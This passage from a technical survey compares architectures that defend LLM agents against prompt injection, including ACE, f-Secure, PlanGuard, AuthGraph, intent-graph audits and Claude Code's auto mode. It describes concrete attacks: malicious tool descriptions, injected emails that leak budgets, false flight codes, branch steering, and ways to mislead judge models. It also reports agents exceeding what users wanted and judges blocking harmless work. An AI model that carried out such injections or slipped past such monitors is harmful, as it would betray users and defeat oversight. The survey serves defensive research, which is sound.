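The software makes the first call and shows the model the calendar entries. The model then writes the text of the email, which the plan left blank. The plan has already fixed the two tools, their order and the recipient, so an injected entry can change only that text. The protection therefore depends on what the plan leaves blank. If the agent had to find John's address in an old email, the plan would have to leave the recipient blank too, and injected text could change it.

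The **dual model** design uses the two models that Willison proposed in 2023. The privileged model requests today's calendar, and the software stores the entries under a name such as `$SCHEDULE` and returns only the name. The privileged model then has the quarantined model, which has no tools, turn `$SCHEDULE` into an email called `$BODY`. Finally, the privileged model calls the email tool with `$BODY` and John's address, and the software inserts the real text when it makes the call. The privileged model can choose each step as it goes, rather than settling the whole sequence at the start, because it has read only the user's request and the variable names.

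When the privileged model needs to know something about the data, the quarantined model can answer in a format too narrow to contain an instruction, such as a number or a yes or no. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that looks for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounting department. A separate model reads each file and reports only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can cause the agent to send it to the accountants, but it can't affect how the agent treats any other file.

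With **code-then-execute**, the model writes a complete program before any of it runs. With new variable names, the program for the schedule is:

```python
entries = calendar.read(today)
body = quarantined_model("format this as an email", entries)
email.write(body, "john.doe@company.com")
```

The program can also contain branches and loops. CaMeL follows this design. No model chooses tools once the program has started, so CaMeL needs no gateway to compare a model's choices with the plan.

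All four designs trust the user's request. If the user pastes in text from a malicious website, the model reads any injected instruction before it makes its plan. An agent can delete the request from the context after choosing its actions, which keeps the pasted text from influencing the reply, but the text may already have influenced the choice of actions.

### Why a tool's description is untrusted too

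A model needs to know what tools it has to plan well, so most systems show it a description of each tool before it makes a plan. The developer of a third-party app supplies that app's description. The definition by Peters-Gill and colleagues treats tool descriptions as trusted, so a system could satisfy it while faithfully carrying out a plan shaped by a malicious description.

*ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the problem with two fare-calculating apps, an honest one called MetroHail and a malicious one called QuickRide. QuickRide's description included an instruction to leave MetroHail out. The planner followed it, and the user saw only QuickRide's price. In their slides on *ACE*, Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026) give a more dangerous example, a calculator whose description includes an instruction to use a different tool to delete all the user's files.

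The fare attack was against *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024), a system designed to protect users from untrustworthy apps. It runs each app in its own environment with its own copy of a model. Apps can exchange information only through a central hub and with the user's permission. The isolation added less than 30% to the running time for about three quarters of the test requests.

But isolating the apps from each other does not hold the hub to a plan. Li and colleagues explain that the hub's planner writes a detailed plan, but the hub keeps only its list of apps. A second model then picks the next app after reading what the earlier ones returned. QuickRide could therefore attack through its output as well as its description. In one test, its output made this model report an inflated fare for MetroHail. In another, it made the model stop before calling MetroHail.

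A list of permitted apps is a coarse policy, much like a control-flow check that lets any call reach any marked function. Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao (2024) tested IsolateGPT, then called SecGPT, in *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*. In the test, the user asked the system to read emails about budgets and notify a manager if any budget was over $1,000. One email contained an injection, and the system sent the private budgets to the attacker. The email tool was on the list because the task required it, so the system treated the extra message as legitimate.

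Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao built a system of their own, f-Secure, which keeps untrusted data away from its planner but trusts the descriptions of its tools. Li and colleagues compare both systems with ACE against two kinds of attacker. The weak attacker controls what an app does and returns. The strong one also writes the app's description and its *schema*, the specification of its inputs and outputs. The table shows which attackers each system is designed to stop:

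| What the attacker targets | IsolateGPT | f-Secure | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which apps the plan uses | Weak | Weak | Weak and strong |
| What happens as the plan runs | Neither | Weak | Weak and strong |
| Whether the task gets finished | Neither | Weak | Weak and strong |
| The user's private data | Depends on the user's decisions | Neither | Weak and strong |

ACE's own designers made this comparison, and they ran attacks against IsolateGPT but not f-Secure. Their verdict on how f-Secure fares against the strong attacker is still fair, because Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao state that they assume the tools and their descriptions are trustworthy.

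### Planning without seeing the apps

ACE stands for Abstract-Concrete-Execute, the three phases in which it handles a request. The model that sets the control flow runs in the first phase and receives no information about the installed apps.

This *abstract planner* reads only the user's request and, if the operator provides one, a trusted note about the setting in which the agent works. It invents the apps it would like to have, giving each a name, a description, and types for its inputs and output. It then writes a program that uses them. For the schedule request, the program might look like this:

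```python
def main():
    address: str = ContactFinder(name="John Doe")
    entries: str = CalendarReader(day="today")
    body: str = TextFormatter(text=entries)
    status: str = EmailSender(to=address, text=body)
    return status
```

These four apps don't need to exist under those names. Li and colleagues rely on the fact that real apps fall into broad groups, such as apps that read files or send messages, so a planner can guess what is likely to be available.

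The program is written in a small subset of Python that allows `if` statements, `for` loops that only count through whole numbers, and `while` loops whose condition is a single variable. The subset has no lists or dictionaries, and no functions that run text as code. These limits make the program easier to analyse automatically before it runs.

In the second phase, the *concrete planner* matches each invented app to an installed one. It first discards the installed apps whose descriptions are not similar enough to the invented app's. A language model then decides whether each remaining app can do the job. If an app can, the model writes a short piece of code to convert the inputs and outputs.

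This model does read untrusted descriptions, but it evaluates each pair separately. When it evaluates MetroHail, QuickRide's description isn't in its context and so can't influence the result. QuickRide's description could still sway the model toward choosing QuickRide, but it can't add or remove steps in the plan.

Several apps may fit the same role. In an earlier, longer version of *ACE* (2025), Li, Mallick and colleagues prefer the combination that needs the fewest privileges. For example, ACE chooses a set of apps that needs access only to the network over one that also needs access to the user's files.

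### Checking where the data will go

Before anything runs, ACE also checks that the plan will not send private data to an app that shouldn't have it. This is a form of *information-flow control*, which labels data and restricts where it may go. A label in ACE is a set of categories, such as medical, financial and personal. Each app has a clearance, which is also a set. If a plan passes the values *x*₁ to *xₙ* to an app *f*, the check requires

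label(*x*₁) ∪ … ∪ label(*xₙ*) ⊆ clearance(*f*)

The app must therefore have clearance for every category in its combined inputs. If a plan loads the user's bank details, labelled financial, and passes them to an email app cleared only for personal data, ACE rejects the plan because {financial} is not contained in {personal}. ACE labels an app's output with the app's whole clearance, because the app may have used anything it was allowed to see.

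Some leaks are harder to spot. In this fragment, based on one by Li and colleagues, no statement copies `secret` into `hint`:

```python
if secret[0] == "0":
    hint = "0"
else:
    hint = "1"
```

But anyone who sees `hint` learns whether `secret` begins with a zero. ACE therefore adds the condition's label to every value the program sets inside the branch.

A loop can also leak data on a later pass even if its first pass is safe. If it sends the variable `a` over the network and then loads the bank details into `a`, the first pass sends only an empty string, but the second sends the bank details. ACE keeps applying its rules to the loop until the labels stop changing, then checks every step against the final labels.

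Users have to label their own data sources and requests, and ACE will miss a leak if they get a label wrong. Li and colleagues also don't formally guarantee that the analysis catches every leak, because Python's behaviour is too complex. They suggest that a purpose-built language for plans could make such a guarantee possible.

In the third phase, a program called the orchestrator runs each app in a separate container with only the privileges that app needs. The plan runs in its own container and cannot access files or call apps directly. Its calls go through the orchestrator, which checks that inputs and outputs have the right types.

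Li and colleagues repeated their three attacks against ACE, and none succeeded. When QuickRide returned an instruction in a field meant for a number, the user saw MetroHail's correct fare and a type error for QuickRide. The type check would not have caught an instruction in a text field. But no model in ACE reads an app's output to decide what to do next, so an instruction there couldn't have changed the plan.

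### How ACE performed

Li and colleagues tested ACE's security on two sets of simulated attacks. One, InjecAgent, has 1,054 cases in which one app's output tells the agent to use another app chosen by the attacker. ACE never ran the attacker's app, whichever models it used. This mainly confirms that the software works as designed, since ACE makes its plan before the injected text appears. For comparison, 7% of the attacks succeeded against a small model trained to tell instructions from data.

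In 2,000 trials on Agent Security Bench, which covers ten kinds of agent, ACE called an attacker's app three times, but not because of the injected text. In one case, a user asked about the risks of investing in a new sector, and the concrete planner chose the attacker's app because it claimed to analyse markets. Li and colleagues don't count these cases as security failures because the app suited the task. That is reasonable in a test of prompt injection, but a dishonest developer's app can still be chosen this way. ACE controls which kinds of step an agent takes, but it doesn't establish that the app behind each step is honest.

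The tests of usefulness gave more varied results. On InjecAgent, a run counted as successful if ACE called the right app without an error, even if the answer was wrong. LangChain's tool-usage benchmark, which contains no attacks, is more demanding because it checks the final answer. Its three suites ask the agent to type a word with one tool, to type a word with 26 tools that each produce one letter, and to answer questions from a small database. The table shows the percentage of successful runs:

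| Models | InjecAgent | One tool | 26 tools | Database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.6 | 100 | 80 | 81.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | not reported | 95 | 80 | 85.7 |
| GPT-4o with o3-mini | 85.3 | 100 | 80 | 66.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.7 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 60.2 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

ACE reached at least 80% on every LangChain suite with GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, but not when it combined GPT-4o with o3-mini. All five models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

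Li and colleagues did not run an unprotected agent on the LangChain suites, so their results don't show how much ACE reduces an agent's usefulness. As a rough comparison, f-Secure scored 100%, 100% and 95% on the same three suites with the older GPT-4 Turbo. f-Secure's planner has access to the tool descriptions and can adjust its next step based on trusted results, which may explain part of the difference.

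Each LangChain request cost between $0.01 and $0.55 in model fees and took between 11 and 48 seconds on average, depending on the suite and the models. The 26-tool suite was the most expensive because ACE has to compare many pairs of invented and installed apps. With GPT-4.1, ACE took 21 seconds per request on that suite. IsolateGPT's published figure is 127 seconds with only 13 tools, though the two systems ran in different set-ups.

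The longer version of the paper examines two failures. In one, the user asked ACE to "find my future flight". The abstract planner invented an app that searches for upcoming flights by airport and date. The installed app instead looked up existing bookings, so the concrete planner did not match it to the invented one, and ACE could not carry out the plan. An ordinary agent would have read the installed app's description and probably realised that the user meant a flight they had already booked. Li and colleagues suggest that users can avoid such failures by making their requests more detailed.

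The other failure was a bug unrelated to security. The user wanted details about a file on Dropbox, and ACE found the right app. But the conversion code looked for the file's size in the wrong part of the result, and the plan stopped with an error.

ACE also handles only single requests, not conversations, and each app has to work on its own.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

The main objection to all these designs is that an agent often can't know what to do until it has read something. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge this problem for an assistant that works with files, since the right command may depend on what an earlier one found. *PreFlect* (2026) points out that agents in general discover many obstacles, such as an empty tool result or missing information, only during the task, and that these can make the original plan unworkable.

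Studies of web-browsing agents differ on how much this matters. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that agents improved substantially after revising their plans once. The revised plans were less like those a person would write, but the agents completed more of the steps, apparently because they had explored the site by then.

*Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026), by contrast, reports that agents with plans they could not update succeeded more consistently than single agents that planned as they went. The test used 158 hard tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites. The single agents often repeated the same actions, lost track of their progress or marked parts of the task as finished too early. The difference may be due more to those agents than to flexible planning. Across all the kinds of planning tested, agents completed only 45 of the 158 tasks even once.

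### Branches, loops and narrower agents

A plan can allow for things the planner doesn't yet know. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who asks whether Bob and Alice live in the same city. The planner doesn't know where they live, or even whether the database contains them, but it needs to know only the structure of the task to write a program. The program looks up both names and stops with a message if either is missing. Otherwise it finds each person's location, looks up the two cities and compares them.

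Loops help in a similar way. If a user asks an assistant to tell their regular collaborators about a holiday, the plan can't list the recipients in advance, but it can include a loop that sends one message to each person a search finds. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an assistant for email and calendars would rarely need untrusted data to determine which actions it takes or in what order, and they expect a sufficiently flexible plan to reduce the assistant's usefulness only slightly.

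A fixed plan works only for situations the planner foresees. If a website asks for a document the user hasn't mentioned, a plan with no branch for that request will fail. The planner could add a branch for every possibility, but each branch is another path that an attacker's data may trigger.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues prefer to build narrower agents because they doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees with today's kind of language model. They think an agent built for one application can. For example, a developer could have listed in advance the few actions that Cline's bug-sorting agent needed.

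Their other case studies show how much a narrower design can give up. An agent that answers questions from a database can write a query and the code to analyse the results without reading the results itself. This keeps injected text in the database from reaching the model, but the agent can't tell whether the data answered the question, or try a better query if it didn't.

For a coding agent, they suggest that a quarantined model convert outside documentation into a strict list of functions, for instance with names of at most 30 characters. The agent would lose the explanations and examples that programmers usually rely on. These designs don't avoid that loss, so they limit the agent to work where it is tolerable.

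### Replanning from trusted input only

f-Secure lets an agent change its mind as long as only trusted information can change it. Its planner writes one step at a time. Before each step, it reads the request, the steps so far and any earlier results that came from trusted sources. A security monitor holds back everything else. The planner can still use an untrusted result by referring to it by number, for example to have a separate model summarise it, but it never reads the text.

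In the request about budgets, the agent finds three emails. Two are from colleagues and give budgets of $724 and $1,024, and the third is from the attacker. The monitor labels each email separately, so the planner reads the colleagues' emails but never sees the attacker's. Because one budget is over $1,000, the planner adds a step to notify the manager. If a step merges trusted and untrusted text into one file, the whole file counts as untrusted.

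Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao prove a guarantee for this design. Let *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ be two versions of all the information the system can reach, which are identical in their trusted parts but may differ in any other way. For every request *q* and every sequence of steps *π*, the guarantee is

Pr[*π* | *q*, *Q*₁] = Pr[*π* | *q*, *Q*₂]

Even an attacker who rewrites every untrusted email and web page therefore can't make any sequence of steps more or less likely. The formula uses probabilities because a language model may give different answers to the same input. The proof assumes that the planner reads only trusted text, that the software runs each step with only the tool and data named in that step, and that the tools behave as specified.

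This is stricter than a program with branches. Suppose a program read all three emails and notified the manager if any budget was over $1,000. The attacker could trigger the notification by inventing a large budget, but could not choose who received it. In f-Secure, the attacker's email cannot even affect whether the notification is sent.

On InjecAgent, attacks without extra persuasive text succeeded 17% to 52% of the time against an unprotected agent, depending on which of four models it used, and none succeeded against f-Secure. On the LangChain suites, f-Secure was about as accurate as the unprotected agent with the stronger models, but with GPT-3.5 Turbo its score on the 26-tool suite fell from 80% to 60%.

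These tests measured security and usefulness separately. In the security test, the researchers marked every tool result as untrusted, so the planner saw none of them. They did not report how many of the users' tasks the agent completed in that test. The results therefore don't show how well f-Secure works when an agent needs untrusted information to choose its next step.

If one of the budgets came from an outside supplier, for example, the planner could not take it into account. The user could mark the supplier as trusted, but then any injected text in the supplier's emails would reach the planner. Trusting only colleagues isn't completely safe either, because a colleague may forward a message from someone else. When an agent visits a website for the first time or fixes an error in unfamiliar code, almost everything that could inform its next step comes from unvetted sources.

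## Can an agent that plans as it goes be checked against a reference plan?

A looser design lets the agent read everything and choose each step in its ordinary loop. A separate planner, which sees the user's request but no tool results, writes down what the task should require. A checker then compares each proposed tool call with this *reference* before the call runs. Even if an attacker controls everything the agent decides, the agent's calls still have to pass the check.

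With a fixed plan such as ACE's, no model chooses tools once the plan starts. When an agent plans as it goes, it works out the task separately from the planner, so its actions often differ from the reference plan for harmless reasons. The agent may look up something that isn't in the plan, or write a date in another format. The checker has to distinguish these differences from ones caused by injected instructions.

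### PlanGuard: a set of expected calls

Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, give a language model the user's request and the definitions of the available tools, and have it list the calls it expects. The list has no order, and each entry consists of a tool and its arguments. The checker then has three possible responses to a call:

- If the call exactly matches an entry, it runs.
- If the tool isn't in the list, plain code blocks the call.
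- If the tool is in the list but the arguments differ, a second model decides whether the call fits the user's intent.

The second model, called the intent verifier, handles cases where, for example, the planner wrote `last_week` and the agent wrote `lastweek`. It reads the request, the list, the proposed call and the reasoning the agent wrote before the call.

Gong and Deng tested PlanGuard on InjecAgent, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent, planner and verifier. They told the agent to obey any command it found in a tool's result, so that the model's own resistance to such commands would not hide PlanGuard's effect. Attacks succeeded 72.8% of the time without PlanGuard and never with it.

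Exact matching alone also stopped every attack, but it raised false alarms in 27% of harmless cases in one part of the benchmark and 38% in the other. The verifier reduced these rates to 1% and 3%.

The perfect score is weak evidence that the verifier works, because InjecAgent's attacks generally need a tool that the user's task does not, so the list of permitted tools is enough to stop them. Attacks that use a permitted tool with a malicious argument are harder to stop. Gong and Deng acknowledge that if a user says "Pay the bill in the email", the planner can predict a payment but cannot determine the right amount or recipient. They did not measure how many tasks the agent completed, or the overhead of the extra calls to the planner and verifier.

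### AuthGraph: where each value should come from

A planner that can't predict a value may still be able to specify where it should come from. *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) applies this idea in AuthGraph, whose planner writes an *authorisation graph*, a sequence of expected tools with a permitted source for each argument that matters to security. The graph can require a value to come from the user's request, to be copied from a particular tool's result, or to be worked out by the agent from that result. The planner can also leave the source open.

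Another model turns the agent's actual run into an *execution graph*. This model reads untrusted text, so an injection could mislead it about why the agent did something. The checker therefore takes only the tool calls and arguments from the graph, and looks for the arguments' sources in the original tool results.

If the agent calls an unexpected tool before finishing the planned steps, a model decides whether the call is a harmless helper step, a sign that the agent skipped a step, or suspicious. After the last planned step, plain code blocks any tool outside the authorised set. If the agent should have copied an argument from a tool's result, plain code searches that result for the value. If the search fails, a model judges the argument instead. If the agent calls a planned tool out of order, the call goes straight to the argument check.

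The planner can also mark steps, such as reading an inbox, after which the plan will need more steps, and list the tools those new steps may use. After the agent runs a marked step, the planner reads the result and writes the next steps. Ordinary code rejects any tool that isn't on the list. Untrusted text can influence the reference plan at these points, but only within limits set beforehand.

Wang and colleagues tested AuthGraph on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks. The table shows percentages without and then with AuthGraph:

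| Benchmark and agent model | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 40 → 1 | 79 → 76 | 54 → 58 |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 17 → 1 | 73 → 69 | 43 → 44 |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 39 → 2 | 53 → 51 | 55 → 47 |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 52 → 2 | 50 → 37 | 38 → 31 |

On AgentDojo, AuthGraph raised the average time per task from 5.3 to 9.9 seconds and used about four times as many tokens. The results do not include a false-block rate, but the drop in completed tasks gives a rough idea of the effect of false blocks.

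The AgentDyn figures exclude two successful attacks, from a sample of 60, in which the user had told the agent to act on a source that the attacker had altered. Wang and colleagues argue that the agent did not exceed its authority, because the user had chosen to trust that source.

The same tests give some support to looser checking. With GPT-4o, CaMeL stopped every attack on both benchmarks, but it completed 53% of AgentDojo's tasks and none of AgentDyn's. A simple filter that chooses the agent's tools in advance and hides the rest completed 66% of AgentDojo's tasks and 5% of AgentDyn's. A reference plan that can't be extended during the run seems to work poorly when the agent learns what the task requires only as it reads.

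### Intent graphs: one model call, then plain code

Shavit (2026), in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, has a model write the reference once per task and leaves the routine checking to plain code. The model reads the request, the agent's system message and the tool catalogue, and produces a graph

*G* = (*V*, *E*, Λ, Π, *R*)

*V* is a set of goals, and an edge in *E* from one goal to another means the second must come after the first. For each goal, Λ lists the permitted tools, Π gives a condition their arguments must meet, and *R* specifies whether the agent may repeat the goal. In the tests, the agent could repeat every goal.

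When the agent proposes a call, the code looks for a goal that permits the tool and whose prerequisites are complete. If it finds none, it blocks the call. If it finds one but the call's arguments fail that goal's condition, it flags the call for review.

In one AgentDojo task, the user asks who else is coming to a networking event and wants their email addresses. The graph contains only calendar and contact lookups. The event's description contains an instruction to email an attacker, and the code blocks the call because no goal allows the email tool.

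Two other features reduce false alarms. The audit exempts *local reads*, which are calls to tools that only look up the user's own data, because a lookup triggered by an injection does no harm until the agent writes or sends something. Fetching a web page is not exempt, since the address can carry private data out. A reasoning model called the *guardian* then reviews any call that the code has blocked or flagged. It is given the request, the graph and the agent's calls, but no tool results.

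Shavit replayed logs of a GPT-4o agent from May 2024 on 76 AgentDojo tasks. In this table, an attack counts as stopped if the audit catches its first harmful step. The figures are percentages and do not include the guardian:

| Checks applied | Attack success | Harmless tasks with a blocked or flagged call | Harmless tasks with a blocked call |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | – | – |
| Permitted tools | 9.6 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
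| Tools, arguments and order | 2.0 | 40.4 | 31.1 |
| Permitted tools, local reads exempt | 9.6 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Tools and arguments, local reads exempt | 4.3 | 25.4 | 8.8 |
| Tools, arguments and order, local reads exempt | 2.0 | 31.6 | 23.2 |

The list of permitted tools provides most of the protection. Enforcing the order of tool calls adds little protection and blocks many more harmless tasks. For a program's control-flow graph, by contrast, the policy consists entirely of the graph's edges. This may be because a hijacked agent often needs a tool that the task doesn't use, while a harmless task can often be done in several orders.

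When the code checked tools and arguments but exempted local reads, the guardian approved 7 of the 28 harmless calls that the code had stopped and none of the 226 harmful ones. This reduced the share of harmless tasks with a stopped call from 27.6% to 21.1% for the graphs used in that test. Writing a graph took 3.6 seconds, as did each review by the guardian. The code took about six millionths of a second per call.

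A replay can't show what the agent would have done after a block. The agent might have found another way to carry out the attack, or completed the user's task without the blocked call. Shavit also tried a live test with GPT-5.2, but the unprotected agent ignored the injection in all 20 runs, so there was no attack for the audit to stop.

The results for PlanGuard, AuthGraph and intent graphs don't show which is best, because the studies tested them differently. Gong and Deng told their agent to obey injections, Wang and colleagues ran live agents, and Shavit replayed old logs. Attack success rates differed even for unprotected GPT-4o agents on AgentDojo, at 40% in one study and 45.7% in another.

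### A conference trip under each check

Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to read a conference invitation, book a flight and a hotel, and add the trip to the calendar. In the reference plan, the agent searches for flights and hotels before booking them, and the flight code must come from `search_flights`. But an attacker has altered a hotel listing to include a false flight code, `EVIL-123`, and an instruction to open a web page to verify it.

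The agent checks the user's calendar, which is sensible but not in the reference. It then tries to open the attacker's page and book the false flight. The AuthGraph column below follows the account by Wang and colleagues. The other two apply each system's rules, assuming that its planner expected the same tools:

| Call | AuthGraph | PlanGuard | Intent-graph audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| `check_calendar` | A model accepts it as a helper step | Code blocks it | Code allows it as a local read |
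| `fetch_webpage` | A model finds it suspicious, so the checker blocks it | Code blocks it | Code blocks it, unless the guardian overrules |
| `book_flight` with `EVIL-123` | The code isn't in the flight results, so the checker blocks it | A model decides without seeing the flight results | Code allows it if the graph leaves the flight code open |

PlanGuard treats using the calendar and opening the attacker's page alike, because neither tool is on its list. Neither PlanGuard nor the intent graph can detect that the flight code is false, because no planner could know the right one in advance. Shavit tells the planner to leave such values unconstrained, and 61% of the goals in the test graphs had no condition on their arguments.

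AuthGraph's success with the flight code is also less certain than it looks. When the checker can't find the code by searching, it falls back on a model. The published instructions tell this model to object only if it can quote an injected sentence from the permitted tool's results. But the injected sentence is in the hotel listing, not the flight results, so a model that followed the instructions literally would accept `EVIL-123`.

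*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) suggests a general rule for judging departures from a reference, which is that information found during a task may fill in the authority the user has already given but may not expand it. A flight code from the flight search fills in the user's request for a flight, while the instruction to open a web page would expand it. *AgentTracer* (2026) applies a similar rule, letting an outside source supply missing details only if the user has authorised it to.

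Plain code can enforce this distinction when the reference names the permitted source. Otherwise, a model usually has to judge it.

*ActGuard* (2026) has the agent predict at each step which tools it might plausibly use next, instead of writing a full reference plan at the start. The checker treats a surprising choice as evidence of a violation, but doesn't automatically count it as one. This adapts well to new information, but the agent makes each prediction after reading earlier tool results, so an injection in those results could influence both the prediction and the tool call.

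### When a model judges the match

The proof of control-flow integrity relies on an exact comparison that an attacker cannot tamper with. If a language model makes the comparison instead, nobody can list all the inputs on which it will make a mistake, and an attacker may have written some of them. An error rate, measured on the attacks that someone has tried, then replaces the guarantee.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives machine-checked proofs for agents whose calls pass through a monitor. The proofs compare an agent with an otherwise identical one whose model never obeys untrusted text. They require the plan to be fixed before the agent first reads untrusted text, so they do not cover agents whose model chooses every call.

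Some of the simpler guarantees still hold, depending on what the model is allowed to overrule. In PlanGuard, a tool that isn't in the reference plan never runs, even if an attacker deceives the verifier. Shavit's audit, when used without its guardian, also blocks any write or outward action outside the graph. But the guardian can approve such a call, and so can AuthGraph's model while planned steps remain.

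PlanGuard still guarantees less than control-flow integrity as Peters-Gill and colleagues define it for agents, because its list lets the agent use the permitted tools in any order.

How easily an attacker can mislead a judge depends partly on what the judge reads. PlanGuard's verifier reads the agent's reasoning, which a hijacked agent may have written to justify the attack. Gong and Deng argue that attackers would struggle to hide a persuasive message in a tool-call argument with a strict format, such as a date. But the agent's reasoning and the body of an email have no such format. AuthGraph's argument check can show a model the raw tool results, including any injection in them.

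Shavit hides tool results from the guardian, but an attacker may still influence the arguments the guardian reads. Neither Shavit nor Gong and Deng tested attacks designed to fool the judge.

Two widely used products also keep untrusted text from their judges. In Chrome, a separate model receives only a description of each proposed action and vetoes those that don't serve the user's goal (Parker, 2025, *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*). Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a similar check called auto mode. Both judges compare each action directly with what the user wanted, without a written list of expected calls.

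Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that its judge reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations. A hijacked agent therefore can't use its explanations to persuade the judge, but the judge also can't tell whether the agent found a job number in a query result or made it up.

Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff. It also let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

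Human reviewers may stop fewer dangerous commands than an automated check does. In a test reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each received one planted request to run a dangerous command. They refused 13.6% of these requests, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

Replacing the judge with fixed rules can keep an agent from completing most of its tasks. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) checks the requests that a coding agent's tools make to the operating system, such as to open a file or connect to a server. Fixed rules and remembered decisions handle nearly all these requests, and a model judges the rest. With this system, attacks succeeded 10.6% of the time, and the agent solved 72.9% of its programming tasks. When the researchers removed the model and denied every request the rules didn't cover, no attack succeeded,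 but the agent solved only 8.2% of its tasks.

A judge can also wrongly block harmless tasks without a visible benefit. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, added a judge to an agent based on GPT-5.6, and the share of harmless tasks that failed rose from 7.7% to 11.5%. The judge did not stop the one attack out of 43 that had succeeded without it, but one successful attack is too few to show whether the judge would usually help.

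### References that permit too much or too little

An overly broad reference plan has the same weakness as an overly broad control-flow graph. Dongol gives the example of an assistant that needs the user's approval to send each email. If the approval covers the email tool but not a specific message, an injected call can use the approval first to send private data. The monitor then blocks the reply the user wanted because the approval has already been used. If the approval covers only the exact reply, the injected call can't send anything else.

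A reference plan that approves a tool with any arguments is a coarse-grained policy. The lack of detail is the biggest problem for coding agents, because a single shell tool can delete files, install software or contact a server. If the plan permits the shell tool without restricting its commands, it allows almost any action.

Even a specific command may not show what it will do. Joos and Pradel tested Drift, an earlier system that compares an agent's calls with a plan. Commands injected into the task description succeeded 34% of the time with Drift and 98% without it. But attacks hidden in malicious tools, planted scripts or a project's own tests always succeeded with Drift. Running the tests was a normal part of the task, and Drift could not detect what they did. In the attacks with planted scripts, the altered task description included an instruction to run the script, so Drift added that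 step to the plan.

Some requests require a broad reference plan. If a user asks an agent to do whatever an email says, the planner can't tell which tools the agent will need. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that attacks succeeded much more often on requests like this than on those that specified the action.

An agent's planner can permit too much and too little in the same reference plan, whereas a compiler errs on the side of extra edges. Shavit's graphs permitted an average of about four tools from catalogues of 11 to 28, but at least 15% of harmless tasks needed a tool that the graph left out, and many goals placed no limit on the arguments passed to tools.

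A missing permission does less harm to an agent than to a program, because the agent can look for another way to complete its task. Chrome sends a rejected action back to the planning model with feedback, and can return control to the user after repeated failures. Anthropic says a false block in Claude Code usually leads to just one retry. Designers can therefore make a reference stricter than a compiler could make a control-flow graph.

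A hijacked agent can try again after a blocked action. When Claude Code's judge has blocked three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and hands the decision to the user.

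## What can injected text still do when the plan holds?

Suppose a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to John Doe, whose address is somewhere in the user's inbox, and to give up the three o'clock meeting room if the client has cancelled. A code-then-execute agent could write this plan before it reads any email or calendar entry:

```python
entries = calendar.read(today)
mail    = email.search("John Doe")
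address = quarantined_model("find John Doe's address", mail)
body    = quarantined_model("format this as an email", entries)
if quarantined_model("has the client cancelled? yes or no", entries) == "yes":
    room.release("15:00")
email.write(body, address)
```

Under this plan, someone who can send the user emails and invitations can put a false appointment in the schedule, divert the email to the wrong address, or make the agent release a room that the user still needs. They can't add a call to the plan, so the agent makes only planned calls, and it makes them in the planned order.

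An attacker can do much the same to a program with a data-only attack, such as changing `is_admin` in the earlier example server. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) draws this comparison and calls such attacks on agents *data injection*.

The attacker's text doesn't need to contain an instruction. An invitation titled "Client cancelled" may be enough to make the agent release the room, and a filter that looks for injected commands would not flag it.

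The definition of control-flow integrity for agents allows untrusted data to choose among a plan's existing branches. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *branch steering*, a term from Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026). *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, the paper that introduced it, studied agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. A planner that can't see the screen has to prepare for login pages, cookie notices and failed clicks. The plans in the study averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four in CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo, and roughly half the steps were fallbacks that a given run never used.

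Each fallback is a path that an attacker may be able to trigger. For example, an agent can mistake an advertisement for a cookie notice and click it, which opens the attacker's website. Listing the permitted actions in the plan can't prevent this, because the same click may open a menu or confirm a bank transfer, depending on what is on the screen.

### Recording where each value came from

A gateway can stop some of these attacks if it has a record of where each value came from. ACE uses labels to keep private data away from the wrong apps. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, which also labels data by trust.

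Each value in FIDES has a trust label, trusted or untrusted, and a secrecy label listing who may read it. When the agent combines values, the result is untrusted if any input was, and only people who may read every input may read the result. If Ana, Ben and Cleo may read one file, and Ben, Cleo and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cleo may read a summary of both.

The decision to make a call has a label too, based on everything the planner had read when it made the decision. Let *ℓ* be the label of the decision and *ℓᵢ* the label of argument *i*. The call may go ahead only if

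*ℓ* ⊑ *π* and *ℓᵢ* ⊑ *πᵢ* for every argument *i*

Here *π* and *πᵢ* are the most restrictive labels the policy accepts, and ⊑ means "no more restrictive than". A trusted value can go anywhere an untrusted one can, but not the other way round.

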